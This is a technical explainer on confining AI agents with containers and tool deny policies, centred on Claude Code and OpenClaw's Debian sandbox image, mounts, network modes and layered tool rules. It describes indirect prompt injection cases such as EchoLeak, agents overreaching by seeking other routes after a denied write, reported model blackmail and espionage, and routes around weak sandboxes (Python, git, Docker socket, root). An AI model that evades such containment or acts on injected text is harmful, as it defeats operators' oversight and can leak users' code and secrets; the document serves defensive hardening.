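# Sandbox images and deny policies for AI agents in containers

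## How a container image and a deny policy restrict an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model acts through tools, which are named functions that read a file, search the web, schedule a job or run a command. The shell tool can do the most, because the model can use it to request almost any command a person could type at a terminal. This tool is called Bash in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and exec in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

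People who deploy AI agents often restrict them with both a container and a deny policy. The agent's commands run in the container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of files, the network and other processes. The container shares the operating-system kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. It starts from an image, a packaged file system, often a small one made from the Linux distribution Debian. The policy contains deny rules, which forbid the agent to use named tools. These rules typically target critical tools, meaning those that can change the agent's own settings, act outside the container or leave lasting effects.

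The container limits what a command can reach once it runs, and the policy limits which tools the model can call. For example, an agent might read a software repository once a week and report which source files have no tests. It has to read files and may need to run a search, but it has no reason to change a file, contact another machine or schedule anything.

### What the restrictions are for

The most obvious danger is a mistaken command. For example, the reporting agent might try to clear a scratch folder but use the wrong path and delete source code. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run Claude Code, lists model error as one of two causes of unintended actions. To guard against such deletions, Claude Code's default mode asks a person before running a removal command that it recognises as deleting the working directory or another critical path, even if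 a rule already allows the command. Anthropic describes this check as "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and refers operators to file-system controls to limit what the agent can write.

The other cause in Anthropic's guide is prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that is written to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. A README file in the repository can contain it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) divides these attacks by who the attacker is. The attacker is the user in the direct form and whoever owns or supplies the outside material in the indirect form. The paper also describes a form with no attacker, in which an unclear request, or drift over a long conversation, overrides the agent's earlier instructions. The reporting agent is exposed mainly to the indirect form, and the attacker can be anyone who gets a file into the repository.

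Indirect injection has worked against commercial products. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw that let a prepared email make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. They also cite a test in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, and another in which attackers succeeded half the time against eight defences by adapting their text to them. The 94.4% should be treated with some caution, because it and an 83.3% from the same test could both have come from a sample of just 18. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, even if the rate were much lower, it would be unwise to leave every refusal to the model, because an attacker gets another try whenever the agent reads something new.

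An agent can also exceed its limits in pursuit of its task with no outsider involved. If asked which files lack tests, it might start writing the tests, be denied permission to save them, and look for another way to do so. Chhabra and colleagues offer only thin evidence on this point. They report that researchers at Anthropic saw models resort to blackmail and corporate espionage when they had a goal and the freedom to pursue it. This is evidence of what a model may do to reach a goal, but not of whether a container would stop it.

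A rule that blocks one form of a command protects better against accidents than against injected instructions or an overreaching agent. An agent that runs a command by mistake isn't trying to get around the rule, but one that is overreaching or following an injected instruction may well try again by another route.

### The path of one tool call

To find the existing tests, the model outputs a text request for the shell tool to run a search command such as `grep -rl test /workspace`, but the command has not run yet. The repository appears inside the container in the `/workspace` folder.

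The model is the first component that could stop a request, by not writing it. Anthropic trains its models to resist injected instructions but also recommends controls outside the model, because a network control can block a transfer of customer data even if the model follows an injected instruction to make it.

The agent's controlling software then compares the request with the policy. In Claude Code, a permission rule can allow the call, block it, or require a person's approval. A policy can also act earlier by removing a tool from those available to the model. OpenClaw's documentation page on its three main controls, *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, covers both blocking calls and removing tools, and OpenClaw logs which rule blocked a call or removed a tool.

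Next, the controlling software checks its sandbox settings to decide whether to run the command in the container or directly on the host. A wrong setting here makes every later restriction irrelevant. The software can also refuse to run the command if no container is available. If a session requires a sandbox and OpenClaw cannot set one up, it blocks the command, which engineers call failing closed.

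If the container image doesn't include `grep`, the shell can't find the program and the agent's command fails with an error. The error looks like a refusal, although no component has checked whether the agent is allowed to search files.

If the program exists, it starts and makes a system call to open each file. The kernel can reject any of these calls. Reading the repository succeeds. If the command had tried to delete a file from a read-only repository, the kernel would have returned an error, regardless of what the policy permitted or why the model issued the command.

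A proxy, a relay program on the host, can add another check when a command contacts another machine. In the layout that Anthropic recommends for hardened containers, the container has no network of its own and can connect to the outside only through the proxy. The proxy can refuse any destination that the operator has not listed. It can also add passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so that the agent can use a service without holding the credentials.

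The command's output, including any errors, goes back to the model as text. The model can then make a new request, so the restrictions have to hold against repeated attempts.

Systems check the policy in different places. In Anthropic's container layouts, Claude Code runs inside the container, alongside the commands it starts. OpenClaw's controlling process, the Gateway, runs outside the container. If the agent's commands can write to the file system that holds the policy's settings, a command could change the rules for the next one, so the operator has to protect those settings separately.

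### What the kernel does for a container

A container combines several kernel features. Docker, a widely used program for building and starting containers, applies some of them by default and others on request. The settings below come mostly from Anthropic's example of a hardened start command.

| Kernel feature | Setting in Docker | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Automatic; `--network none` adds network isolation | Commands finding or affecting processes, mounts and network devices outside the container |
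| Control groups | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | A runaway command exhausting the host |
| Capabilities | `--cap-drop ALL` | A root process in the container using root's special powers |
| Seccomp filter | Default profile, or a custom one | Programs making system calls that the profile does not list |
| AppArmor profile | `docker-default`, or a custom one | File access and operations that the profile forbids |
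| Mounts | `--read-only`; `:ro` on each host folder | Changes to the image's files or to the repository |
| Unprivileged user | `--user 1000:1000`, `no-new-privileges` | Commands running as root or gaining root's rights |

Linux namespaces provide most of a container's isolation. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover mount points, process IDs, network devices, user and group IDs, host names, communication between processes, control groups and clocks. The clock namespace isolates only the clocks that measure elapsed time, so all containers share the host's date and time of day. The kernel's store of cryptographic keys has no namespace. Docker covers both gaps with its system-call filter, which blocks the calls that set the date or use the key store. Docker can also map root in the container to an ordinary user on the host, but this mapping is off by default.

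Control groups measure and limit the use of memory, processor time and disk traffic, but they don't prevent one container from accessing another's data. They matter for the reporting agent when a search command goes wrong and starts thousands of copies of itself. Anthropic's example sets limits of 100 processes and two gigabytes of memory.

On traditional Unix systems, a process run by the root user bypasses all the kernel's permission checks, while any other process has to pass them, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, so a web server can have the right to use a low-numbered network port without root's other powers. Docker starts every container with a reduced set of capabilities, so even a root process in the container cannot mount file systems or load kernel modules. Docker advises operators to remove every capability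 that their programs do not need. A program that only reads text files should need none.

Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, filters system calls. Docker's default profile disables around 44 of more than 300. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a way to expose less of the kernel to a program. A filter can check a call's number and the plain values passed with it, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory. Programs pass file names as pointers, so a filter cannot distinguish the repository from the scratch folder. Child processes inherit the filter, which suits a shell tool because the filter then applies to every program the shell starts.

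The layers overlap on purpose. For example, Linux has let any process create a new user namespace without special privilege since version 3.8, so removing capabilities doesn't prevent this, but Docker's seccomp profile blocks the `unshare` call that creates one. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* cites CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw whose exploitation depended on this call, as a case the filter would have stopped.

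AppArmor, a security module of the Linux kernel, can restrict access by file name. Docker gives the example of a custom profile for a web server container. The container's image includes the system monitor `top`, but trying to run it fails with "Permission denied" because the profile forbids that file. However, a profile in "complain" mode only logs violations, and a container started in privileged mode runs without an AppArmor profile unless the operator names one.

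Mounts determine which host files the agent can see. The repository is a bind mount, a host folder made visible inside the container. In OpenClaw, a bind mount is writable unless the operator marks it read-only, so forgetting that setting would give the reporting agent write access to the source code. Anthropic's example also makes the image's own files read-only and provides in-memory folders for scratch work, which disappear when the container stops.

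An agent with read-only access can still read secrets. Anthropic lists files that commonly hold them, including `.env` files with database passwords, package-registry tokens and private keys, and suggests copying only the necessary source files into the container. Cutting off the network reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent can still send data to any destination on the proxy's list. It can also include a password in the report, which somebody presumably reads or forwards.

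Mounting the Docker socket in a sandbox cancels nearly every restriction in the table. Programs use this socket to send commands to Docker, which normally runs with root's rights on the host. Anyone who controls Docker can start a new container with full write access to the host's entire file system. OpenClaw warns that mounting the socket effectively gives the sandbox control of the host. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat their isolation even when every setting is correct.

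### Image, start settings and policy

The image, the start settings and the tool policy are three separate decisions, and making one does not settle the others. Operators can easily attribute a restriction to the wrong one, particularly when the image is slim, meaning that it omits most optional packages.

If the reporting agent's image does not contain `curl`, a common program for fetching web pages, an injected command that calls `curl` fails. But if the container has a network, the agent can instead use any other program in the image that can open a connection, or write a script for an interpreter it finds there. If it also runs as root on a writable file system, it can install the missing package. A slim image does reduce the number of programs that might contain flaws or be useful to an intruder, but it sets no permissions. An image may at most name a default user, which the start command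 can override.

A container's abilities depend on its start settings as well as its image. Docker's documentation gives an example using the ordinary Debian image. One option turns off the seccomp profile, and the container can then create namespaces that the default profile would have blocked. The image is identical in both cases, so a reviewer could not find the difference by inspecting its contents.

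According to OpenClaw's documentation, the sandbox settings determine where tools run, and the tool policy determines which tools the agent can call. A third control, elevated execution, lets a command run outside an ordinary sandbox, which is one reason a correctly configured container does not prove that the agent is confined. If a scheduling tool runs in the controlling software, outside the container, the container's kernel restrictions do not apply to it, and only the policy can keep the reporting agent from using it to schedule a job.

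The deny policy does little to restrict what a permitted command does. OpenClaw's tool rules match tool names and do not examine the effects of shell commands. If an operator denies the writing and editing tools but leaves exec available, the agent can still write files through the shell. For a read-only agent, OpenClaw therefore advises also denying the shell and related tools, unless the sandbox's file system or another boundary enforces read-only access.

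The operator of the reporting agent therefore has two sound designs to choose from. In the first, the agent has no shell tool and reads files one by one through a reading tool, so the policy does most of the restricting. In the second, the agent has a shell tool and can search the whole repository in one command, but the read-only mount has to restrict it. The second design is more convenient but relies more on the start settings.

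### Deny rules, allow lists and new tools

A policy can use a deny list, an allow list or both. With only a deny list, the agent can call every tool its software offers except those listed. With an allow list, it can call only the listed tools, except any that are also on the deny list. Blocking everything unlisted is known as default deny. OpenClaw follows this scheme. Its deny rules always override its allow rules, and a non-empty allow list blocks every tool not on it.

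The difference appears when *T* grows. Suppose the agent software offers tools for reading, writing, editing, running commands and scheduling, and the operator denies all but the first, so the reporting agent can only read. An update then adds a tool that sends messages. The new tool is not on the deny list, so the agent can now send what it has read to other people, even though nobody changed the policy. An allow list containing only the reading tool would block the new tool until the operator added it. Denying whole groups of tools reduces this risk, but only if the developers put the new tool in a group the operator has already denied.

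Computer scientists preferred lists of permissions to lists of prohibitions long before there were AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *Principles*. They credit the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They argue that errors in a list of permissions are easier to notice, because they tend to block something legitimate and the person affected complains. An error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

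OpenClaw's documentation describes an everyday example of the first kind. Operators who connect external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to agents, may find them missing from sandboxed sessions because the sandbox's tool policy must allow them separately. The documentation explains how to fix this, but an operator tired of adding entries one at a time may permit a whole group and give up much of the protection.

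An allow list can also be permissive. Docker's seccomp profile denies system calls by default but still allows most of the kernel's calls. It blocks calls that a later kernel may add, but its maintainers have to revise it when something it permits turns out to be dangerous. For example, programs in a container may open network sockets, but the profile now blocks the socket family that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions because of a flaw, CVE-2026-31431.

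## OpenClaw's Debian sandbox image and container settings

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine and operates programs there with little supervision. It launched in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*.

Sandboxing is off by default. When an operator turns it on, the Gateway stays on the host and runs the agent's commands and file tools in a container, normally through Docker. OpenClaw's main guide to the feature, *Sandboxing*, says it is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. How much damage the model can do depends partly on the image but mostly on the settings Docker uses to start the container.

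### The image recipe

Operators build the image on their own machines because OpenClaw doesn't publish a finished copy. Docker follows a list of instructions called a Dockerfile, and the one in OpenClaw's *Images and setup* has seven.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `FROM debian:trixie-slim` | Starts from the small official image of Debian 13 |
| `ENV DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` | Keeps the package installer from asking questions during the build |
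| `RUN apt-get update`, then `apt-get install` | Installs seven packages and deletes the downloaded package lists |
| `RUN useradd`, for a user named `sandbox` | Creates an ordinary user with a home folder |
| `USER sandbox` | Makes that user the default for commands in the container |
| `WORKDIR /home/sandbox` | Sets the folder in which commands start |
| `CMD ["sleep", "infinity"]` | Keeps the container running without doing any work |

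The slim variant of Debian's official image mainly leaves out manual pages and other documentation. It still has a shell, the standard file utilities and `apt-get`, Debian's package installer.

The seven added packages are bash, ca-certificates, curl, git, jq, python3 and ripgrep. Bash is the shell that interprets the agent's commands, ripgrep searches text quickly, jq processes structured data, and ca-certificates lets programs verify the identity of secure websites. The recipe skips packages that Debian only recommends, such as the SSH client that git can use to reach remote repositories. The reporting agent from the previous section could do its whole job with this image, using ripgrep to search for tests, git to look up a file's history and Python to put the report together.

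The `sandbox` user has the user ID 1000, which is also the ID of the first ordinary user on many Linux machines. Linux checks file permissions by ID, so on those machines the agent can change that person's files in any folder the operator mounts as writable. A third-party guide, it-huset's *Custom Sandbox Images*, warns that OpenClaw relies on this ID and that running as another user, or as root, will break the workspace mounts.

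A Bookworm-based copy of the recipe from darkfire514, in *OpenClawBot / Dockerfile.sandbox*, installs the same seven packages but does not create this user. It has no `USER` line, so its containers run as root unless the start settings name another user. An operator who replaces the image should therefore check its default user.

The idle start command keeps the container available between tool calls. OpenClaw reuses the container until it has been idle for 24 hours or is seven days old. Reuse saves time, but a script or background process left by one command can still be there when the next one runs.

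### What a slim image does not prevent

Because the image includes Python, the agent can usually work around a missing program. Python's standard library can open network connections, copy and delete files, and read most common data formats. The agent can also send files to a remote server with Git, and find passwords with the same search tool it uses to find tests.

Removing Python would break OpenClaw, because its write and edit tools use Python inside the container. The image leaves out Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and has no compiler. Without a compiler, it is harder to build a kernel exploit inside the container, but one that is already compiled could still arrive in a repository or an attachment.

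The container's start settings provide the stronger protection. Curl, git and Python all fail to connect if the container has no network, and none of them can change the repository if it is read-only.

### The move to Trixie and the missing image

OpenClaw's default sandbox image is now `openclaw-sandbox:trixie-slim`, based on Debian 13. It used to be `openclaw-sandbox:bookworm-slim`, based on Debian 12. OpenClaw's documentation gives no date or version number for the change. It probably came after February 2026, because it-huset's guide covers version 2026.2.16 and still lists Bookworm as the default.

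The move affects software versions more than the agent's permissions. Python, for example, goes from 3.11 in Debian 12 to 3.13 in Debian 13. After upgrading OpenClaw, operators have to build the new image before they start new sandboxes. A custom image built on Bookworm stays on Bookworm until the operator rebuilds it.

If the default image is missing, OpenClaw stops the run and shows the operator how to build it. OpenClaw's *Images and setup* explains that it stops because plain Debian lacks the Python that the write and edit tools need. OpenClaw also does not fall back on an old Bookworm image, because its operating system and tools differ from what the new version expects.

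Earlier versions of OpenClaw did substitute plain Debian for a missing sandbox image. SynapseAI's *ensureDockerImage() silently overwrites custom sandbox image with plain debian* reposts a bug report in which OpenClaw gave plain Debian the missing image's name, and the write and edit tools then stopped working. The repost is a weak source, but it-huset describes the same behaviour and says the shell then could not find git.

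The substitution could also weaken security. Plain Debian runs as root by default, so an operator who relied on the image for the unprivileged user would have lost that protection without warning. Stopping the run is safer, although it can come as a surprise. OpenClaw's diagnostic command, `openclaw doctor`, treats a missing default image as a warning and lets the update continue, so if the operator overlooks the warning, a weekly report might fail days later.

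### The common image and the browser image

OpenClaw offers a larger "common" image for agents that do software development. It adds Node 24, the package manager pnpm, and the system libraries and fonts that the Chromium browser needs. According to it-huset, the Bookworm version also had compilers for Go and Rust, basic build tools and the package managers Bun and Homebrew. These programs save the agent work and give an intruder more to use, but they don't change what the kernel permits. For example, a package manager can't download anything without a network. The reporting agent needs this image only if it must run the project's own tools to find the tests.

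The browser image contains Chromium and software that lets a person watch its screen. OpenClaw runs it in a separate container, which is off by default. Chromium's sandbox normally handles web pages in restricted processes, so an attacker who exploits a flaw there doesn't immediately gain all the browser's rights. OpenClaw always turns this sandbox off in the browser container and provides no setting to restore it. OpenClaw's *Configuration* says that containers lack the kernel features the sandbox needs. One such feature is the creation of user namespaces, which Docker's default seccomp profile blocks.

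With Chromium's own sandbox disabled, an attacker who exploits a flaw in page handling can run code as the container's user, and only the container separates that code from the host. GCVE (2026) lists the disabled sandbox as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-32046, in versions before 2026.2.21. An older edition of OpenClaw's guide described disabling the sandbox as optional, but the newer documentation says it is always disabled. Updating past 2026.2.21 therefore does not guarantee that Chromium's sandbox is on.

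The browser container needs a network because OpenClaw controls Chromium through a port. OpenClaw therefore doesn't support the `none` network setting for this container and puts it on a dedicated Docker network. Operators can restrict which addresses may connect to the control port.

If the operator doesn't specify any mounts for the browser container, it gets the host folders mounted for the agent's commands. A browser with a weakened sandbox could then read the source code in those folders while visiting an unknown website. Setting `browser.binds` to an empty list prevents this.

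### Start settings and defaults

OpenClaw's configuration reference prints a sample with the following values for the ordinary container.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `network` | `none` | Commands cannot contact other machines |
| `readOnlyRoot` | `true` | Commands cannot change the image's files |
| `tmpfs` | `/tmp`, `/var/tmp`, `/run` | Provides scratch folders in memory |
| `capDrop` | `ALL` | Removes root's special powers |
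| `user` | `1000:1000` | Runs commands as an ordinary user |
| `memory`, `memorySwap` | `1g`, `2g` | Allows one gigabyte of memory and another of swap space on disk |
| `cpus` | `1` | Allows the equivalent of one processor |
| `pidsLimit` | `256` | Allows at most 256 processes |
| `workspaceAccess` | `none` | Keeps the agent's main workspace out of the container |
| `scope` | `agent` | Gives each agent one container |

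Operators shouldn't copy the whole sample, because some of its values can only be examples, such as the address of an invented internal server and a writable mount of a source folder. OpenClaw says the sample shows the real defaults, but it turns sandboxing on for some sessions, and sandboxing is off by default. OpenClaw separately confirms that containers have no network, a read-only root and an unprivileged image user by default. It is less clear whether the limits on memory, processors and processes apply when an operator leaves them out, so it is safer to set them explicitly. Docker's `inspect` command shows which limits a running container actually has.

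A read-only root can cause failures that look like permission problems. Many tools keep caches or settings in the user's home folder, which is part of the image, and fail if they can't write there. The usual remedy is to point them to a writable folder. Making the entire root writable just for a cache would be a mistake.

The `none` network setting doesn't cover tools that run in the Gateway, which can still use the host's network connection.

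Programs that use online services often need a password or key. Commands in the sandbox don't inherit the host's environment variables, where such keys are often stored. An operator can pass a key to the container, but every command there can then read it. OpenClaw has a proxy that adds secrets to outgoing requests, much like the one Anthropic recommends, but sandbox containers can't reach it, even with the container's network turned on.

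The workspace setting has three values:

- With `none`, the container gets a separate workspace on the host instead of the agent's main one. OpenClaw still copies incoming attachments into it, so an agent without access to the main workspace can still read a file that contains injected instructions.
- With `ro`, the main workspace appears read-only at `/agent`, and OpenClaw disables its tools for writing and editing files.
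- With `rw`, the main workspace appears at `/workspace`, and the agent can change it.

The reporting agent needs `ro` if the repository is in its main workspace. In this mode, `/workspace` holds the separate sandbox workspace, so an agent that searched there would miss the repository and might report that the project has no tests. An operator who saw that report might switch to `rw` to fix it and grant write access the agent doesn't need.

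### The package-installation error

Suppose the reporting agent has to run a JavaScript tool to list a project's tests. The tool needs Node, which the default image lacks. OpenClaw's `setupCommand` setting runs a command once, just after Docker creates the container, and an operator might use it to install Node with `apt-get`.

Three default settings block the installation, so the operator changes them. Setting `network` to `bridge`, Docker's ordinary network with outside access, lets `apt-get` download packages. Setting `readOnlyRoot` to `false` lets it write to the system folders, and setting `user` to root gives it permission to install system packages. Dropping all capabilities may also cause trouble, because `apt-get` switches users and changes file ownership.

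Each change fixes an error message, and after the last one Node works. However, OpenClaw has no separate installation phase with its own permissions, so after the setup command finishes, the agent also runs as root, with network access and a writable root filesystem. If it later reads an injected instruction, it can install more programs and send the source code to any server it can reach.

The setup command in OpenClaw's sample configuration cannot succeed with the sample's other settings. It is meant to install git, curl and jq, but the lines above it specify no network, a read-only root filesystem and user 1000. The command is also unnecessary with the default image, which already includes all three programs.

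The repair is to install the packages when building the image. The build can use root and the network, because the agent isn't running yet. For Node, a custom recipe needs only four lines:

```dockerfile
FROM openclaw-sandbox:trixie-slim
USER root
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install --yes nodejs
USER sandbox
```

The last line is easy to forget, but without it root remains the image's default user. After the build, the operator enters the new image's name in OpenClaw's `docker.image` setting and restores the default network, root and user settings. The operator should then run `openclaw sandbox recreate` so that the agent doesn't continue in the old container. The same method works for a company's private security certificates, which OpenClaw also advises operators to include in the image.

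A custom image can also start from Debian directly, which makes it easier to build on several machines. The recipe must then supply everything that OpenClaw expects, including Python and the user with ID 1000. The standalone example in it-huset's guide doesn't list Python as a package. Another package may install it as a dependency, but listing it avoids the risk of broken file tools. The guide also recommends specifying an exact image version, because the label `latest` can refer to a different image after each build.

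Custom images take more work because every new package requires a rebuild, and old packages keep their security flaws until someone rebuilds the image. it-huset considers setup commands acceptable for prototypes and for agents that need a network anyway. The second exception seems too generous, because needing a network doesn't give an agent a reason to run as root on a writable system.

Some packages don't require all three changes. Project libraries, for example, can go into a writable workspace instead of the system folders. The operator then has to allow network access but can keep the read-only root and the ordinary user.

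Building everything in advance works only if the operator knows what the agent will need. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget that agents "break the container model" because they immediately try to install packages and change files. Cavage was promoting a Docker product that offers stronger isolation, but his objection is fair for agents that work on unfamiliar software every day. It hardly applies to the reporting agent, which runs the same few programs every week.

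### Bind mounts and the Docker socket

In OpenClaw, each bind mount has a host path, a container path and an optional mode, either `ro` (read-only) or `rw` (writable). A mount without a mode is writable.

The `workspaceAccess` setting doesn't affect additional mounts, so an agent with it set to `ro` can still change files on the host if one of those mounts is writable. OpenClaw also combines the mounts for all agents with those for an individual agent. If the general settings include a writable folder, the reporting agent gets it too, even if its own settings list only a read-only repository, so it is better to keep the general list short and add folders to individual agents.

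OpenClaw now refuses some dangerous mounts. It blocks the Docker socket, the system folders `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys` and `/dev`, and any parent folder that would expose them. It also blocks common credential locations in the user's home folder, including `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.docker`. OpenClaw follows symbolic links before deciding, so it also rejects a path that links to a blocked folder or leads outside the folders from which it permits mounts.

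This list covers well-known locations, so it can miss secrets stored elsewhere, such as a password in a project's `.env` file. OpenClaw advises operators to mount sensitive folders read-only unless the agent has to change them, but it is better to leave keys out of the container.

Mounting the Docker socket read-only stops a program from replacing the socket file, but the program can still send commands through the socket, so OpenClaw has to refuse the mount altogether.

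When the Gateway itself runs in a container, it needs the socket to create the sandbox containers through the host's Docker. This access effectively gives the Gateway's container control of the host, so an operator shouldn't count that container as a second layer of protection around the agent. The agent's own container still has no access to the socket.

Running the Gateway this way can also produce a misleading permission error. Docker looks up workspace paths on the host, while the Gateway looks them up inside its own container. If the two paths differ, the Gateway reports the error when it tries to write to the workspace. Using the same absolute path in both places fixes this, but giving the container more rights would not.

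### Network modes and security profiles

OpenClaw blocks the `host` network mode, in which a container shares the host's network. Commands in the container could otherwise reach services that the host offers only to its own programs, such as a local database without a password.

A container can also join another container's network through a mode whose name begins with `container:`. This is risky because the sandbox gains whatever network access the other container has. For example, if the reporting agent joined the browser's network, it could contact outside servers and the browser's control port. OpenClaw has blocked this mode by default since February 2026, when the release note *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* announced the block as a breaking change. Operators can override the block with a setting whose name begins with `dangerouslyAllow`.

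An agent that has to use online services needs either the ordinary `bridge` mode, which is still available, or a custom network. OpenClaw's Docker settings include no list of permitted destinations, so the network itself has to restrict them. One of it-huset's examples connects the sandbox to a custom network that allows only listed destinations. The operator has to set up that filter separately, because the network's name doesn't restrict traffic.

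Docker's seccomp and AppArmor profiles limit system calls and file operations, and setting either profile to `unconfined` turns it off. According to it-huset's guide, OpenClaw has rejected `unconfined`, host networking and sensitive mounts at startup since version 2026.2.16. Operators can still supply their own profiles. The guide doesn't mention any check of how strict these are, and a custom seccomp profile that permits every system call would protect the host no better than having no profile. Most operators have little reason to replace Docker's defaults.

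Changing the sandbox type can remove all these limits. OpenClaw can run the agent's commands on another machine over SSH, a protocol for remote access, instead of in a local container. The Docker settings don't apply there. The configuration may still contain `network: "none"` after the switch, but which connections the agent can make depends on the remote machine. Podman, an alternative to Docker, uses the same settings as Docker.

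### Shared containers

OpenClaw can create one container for each session, one for each agent, or one for all sandboxed sessions. The last option, `shared`, provides no isolation between sessions. If the reporting agent shares a container with an agent that reads email, a malicious attachment could leave a file in the common workspace, and the reporting agent might later follow the instructions in it. The reporting agent could also read any private files the email agent had saved.

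OpenClaw allows agents to share a container. Sharing uses fewer resources and makes it easy to exchange files, so it can make sense when all the agents handle the same data for the same person. But a shared container doesn't use the mounts an operator sets for individual agents, so a repository mounted only for the reporting agent would not appear in it.

By default, OpenClaw gives each agent its own container. This separates the reporting agent from the email agent, but all conversations with the same agent share a container, which matters if several people use the same assistant in different chat groups. With the `session` setting, each conversation gets its own container and workspace. OpenClaw's minimal example for turning on sandboxing uses `session` instead of the default.

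## OpenClaw's rules for denying tools

Some of OpenClaw's tools, such as the one for scheduling jobs, work through the Gateway, so only the tool policy can keep the reporting agent from using them. The policy consists of lists of tool names in OpenClaw's settings. An operator can put these lists in several places, and OpenClaw applies them one after another to filter the tools the model can call.

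### The five layers

OpenClaw describes five layers of policy. The provider in two of their names is the company or service that supplies the model.

| Layer | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool profile | `tools.profile` | Selects a ready-made allow list |
| Provider tool profile | `tools.byProvider[provider].profile` | Selects another one for a particular provider or model |
| Global and per-agent policy | `tools.allow` and `tools.deny`, for all agents or for one | Names individual tools |
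| Provider policy | `tools.byProvider[provider].allow` and `deny` | Names tools for a particular provider or model |
| Sandbox policy | `tools.sandbox.tools.allow` and `deny` | Names tools for sandboxed sessions only |

*Configuration — tool policy* lists OpenClaw's four profiles in full. The `minimal` profile has a status tool and a few maintenance actions. The `messaging` profile adds tools for sending messages and managing conversations, while `coding` has the file tools, the shell, web access, memory and scheduling. The `full` profile doesn't filter the built-in tools, and neither does leaving the profile unset. OpenClaw gives new local installations the `coding` profile, so the reporting agent can run commands and schedule jobs from the start.

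The provider layers let an operator give some models fewer tools than others. In one of OpenClaw's examples, agents generally have the `coding` profile but get `minimal` when they run on Anthropic's models. Operators might also use these layers to restrict small models. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that looks for risky settings, warns about models of up to 300 billion parameters that have web or browser tools and no sandbox, according to *Security CLI*.

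OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* lists the full order for filtering tools, which has eight steps. Rules for all agents are separate from rules for one agent, and the last step applies rules for subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts. A step can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier step denied. For example, if the operator denies `cron` for all agents, adding `cron` to the reporting agent's own allow list has no effect. An agent's own profile, however, replaces the general one.

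### The policy as a formula

Let *T* be the set of all tools available before filtering, and suppose the policy has *n* layers. Layer *i* has an allow list *A*ᵢ and a deny list *D*ᵢ. If a layer has no allow list, *A*ᵢ equals *T*, and if it has no deny list, *D*ᵢ is empty. The model can then call the tools in the set *C*:

*C* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ) \ (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ)

The model can call a tool if every allow list includes it and no layer denies it. The order of the layers therefore affects which layer removes a tool first, but not which tools remain. A short allow list in any one layer also keeps out tools that later versions of OpenClaw add.

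Operators can extend a profile with the `alsoAllow` setting. For example, none of the three restricted profiles includes the text-to-speech tool, `tts`, so an operator who wants it must add it to `alsoAllow`. In the formula, these additions join the profile's allow list, and the other layers can still remove them. OpenClaw rejects a configuration that sets both `allow` and `alsoAllow` in the same place.

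One of OpenClaw's examples doesn't fit the formula. It gives a support agent the `messaging` profile and an allow list containing only `slack`, and describes the result as the messaging tools plus Slack. Under the stated rules, the allow list should have removed the other messaging tools. OpenClaw documents `alsoAllow` for adding tools to a profile, so an operator who wants to do that should use it and then check which tools the agent has.

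### Missing and empty allow lists

A layer without an allow list lets every tool through. OpenClaw's rule that a non-empty allow list blocks every tool not on it implies that an empty list blocks nothing, although the documentation doesn't say so explicitly. An operator who writes `allow: []` to remove all of an agent's tools may therefore leave them all available.

OpenClaw uses the opposite convention in a newer setting, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, where an empty allow list permits no tools. This setting lets whoever deploys the Gateway place a separate limit on the model's tools. Because both conventions can appear in the same configuration, it is safer to avoid empty lists. An operator can block every tool with `deny: ["*"]`, because deny rules accept wildcards and override allow rules.

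If an allow list names only tools that don't exist, perhaps because the operator hasn't enabled the plugin that supplies them, no tools remain and OpenClaw stops before it sends the prompt to the model. This is sensible because the operator finds out immediately. A misspelled name in a deny list is harder to notice because it matches no tool and the agent runs as usual.

### The default sandbox policy

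OpenClaw has a default allow list and deny list for sandboxed sessions. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* gives eleven allowed tools:

- `exec` and `process`, which run commands and manage those still running in the background
- `read`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`, which work on files
- `sessions_list`, `sessions_history`, `sessions_send`, `sessions_spawn` and `session_status`, which deal with the agent's conversations and subagents

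The deny list has six entries.

| Denied tool | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `browser` | Open and operate websites |
| `canvas` | Display documents in a panel of OpenClaw's Mac app |
| `nodes` | Use phones and computers that the owner has paired with the Gateway |
| `cron` | Create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends |
| `discord` | Act on the chat service Discord, for example by posting messages |
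| `gateway` | Read OpenClaw's settings and start updates |

The `nodes` tool reaches furthest beyond the container. According to OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, the agent can by default request an iPhone's location, contacts and latest photos if the phone's app offers those commands. The agent may also be able to run commands on a paired Mac. The `browser` tool could pose nearly as serious a risk if it controlled the owner's own browser, which is probably logged in to email and other services. By default, a separate setting blocks sandboxed sessions from controlling that browser.

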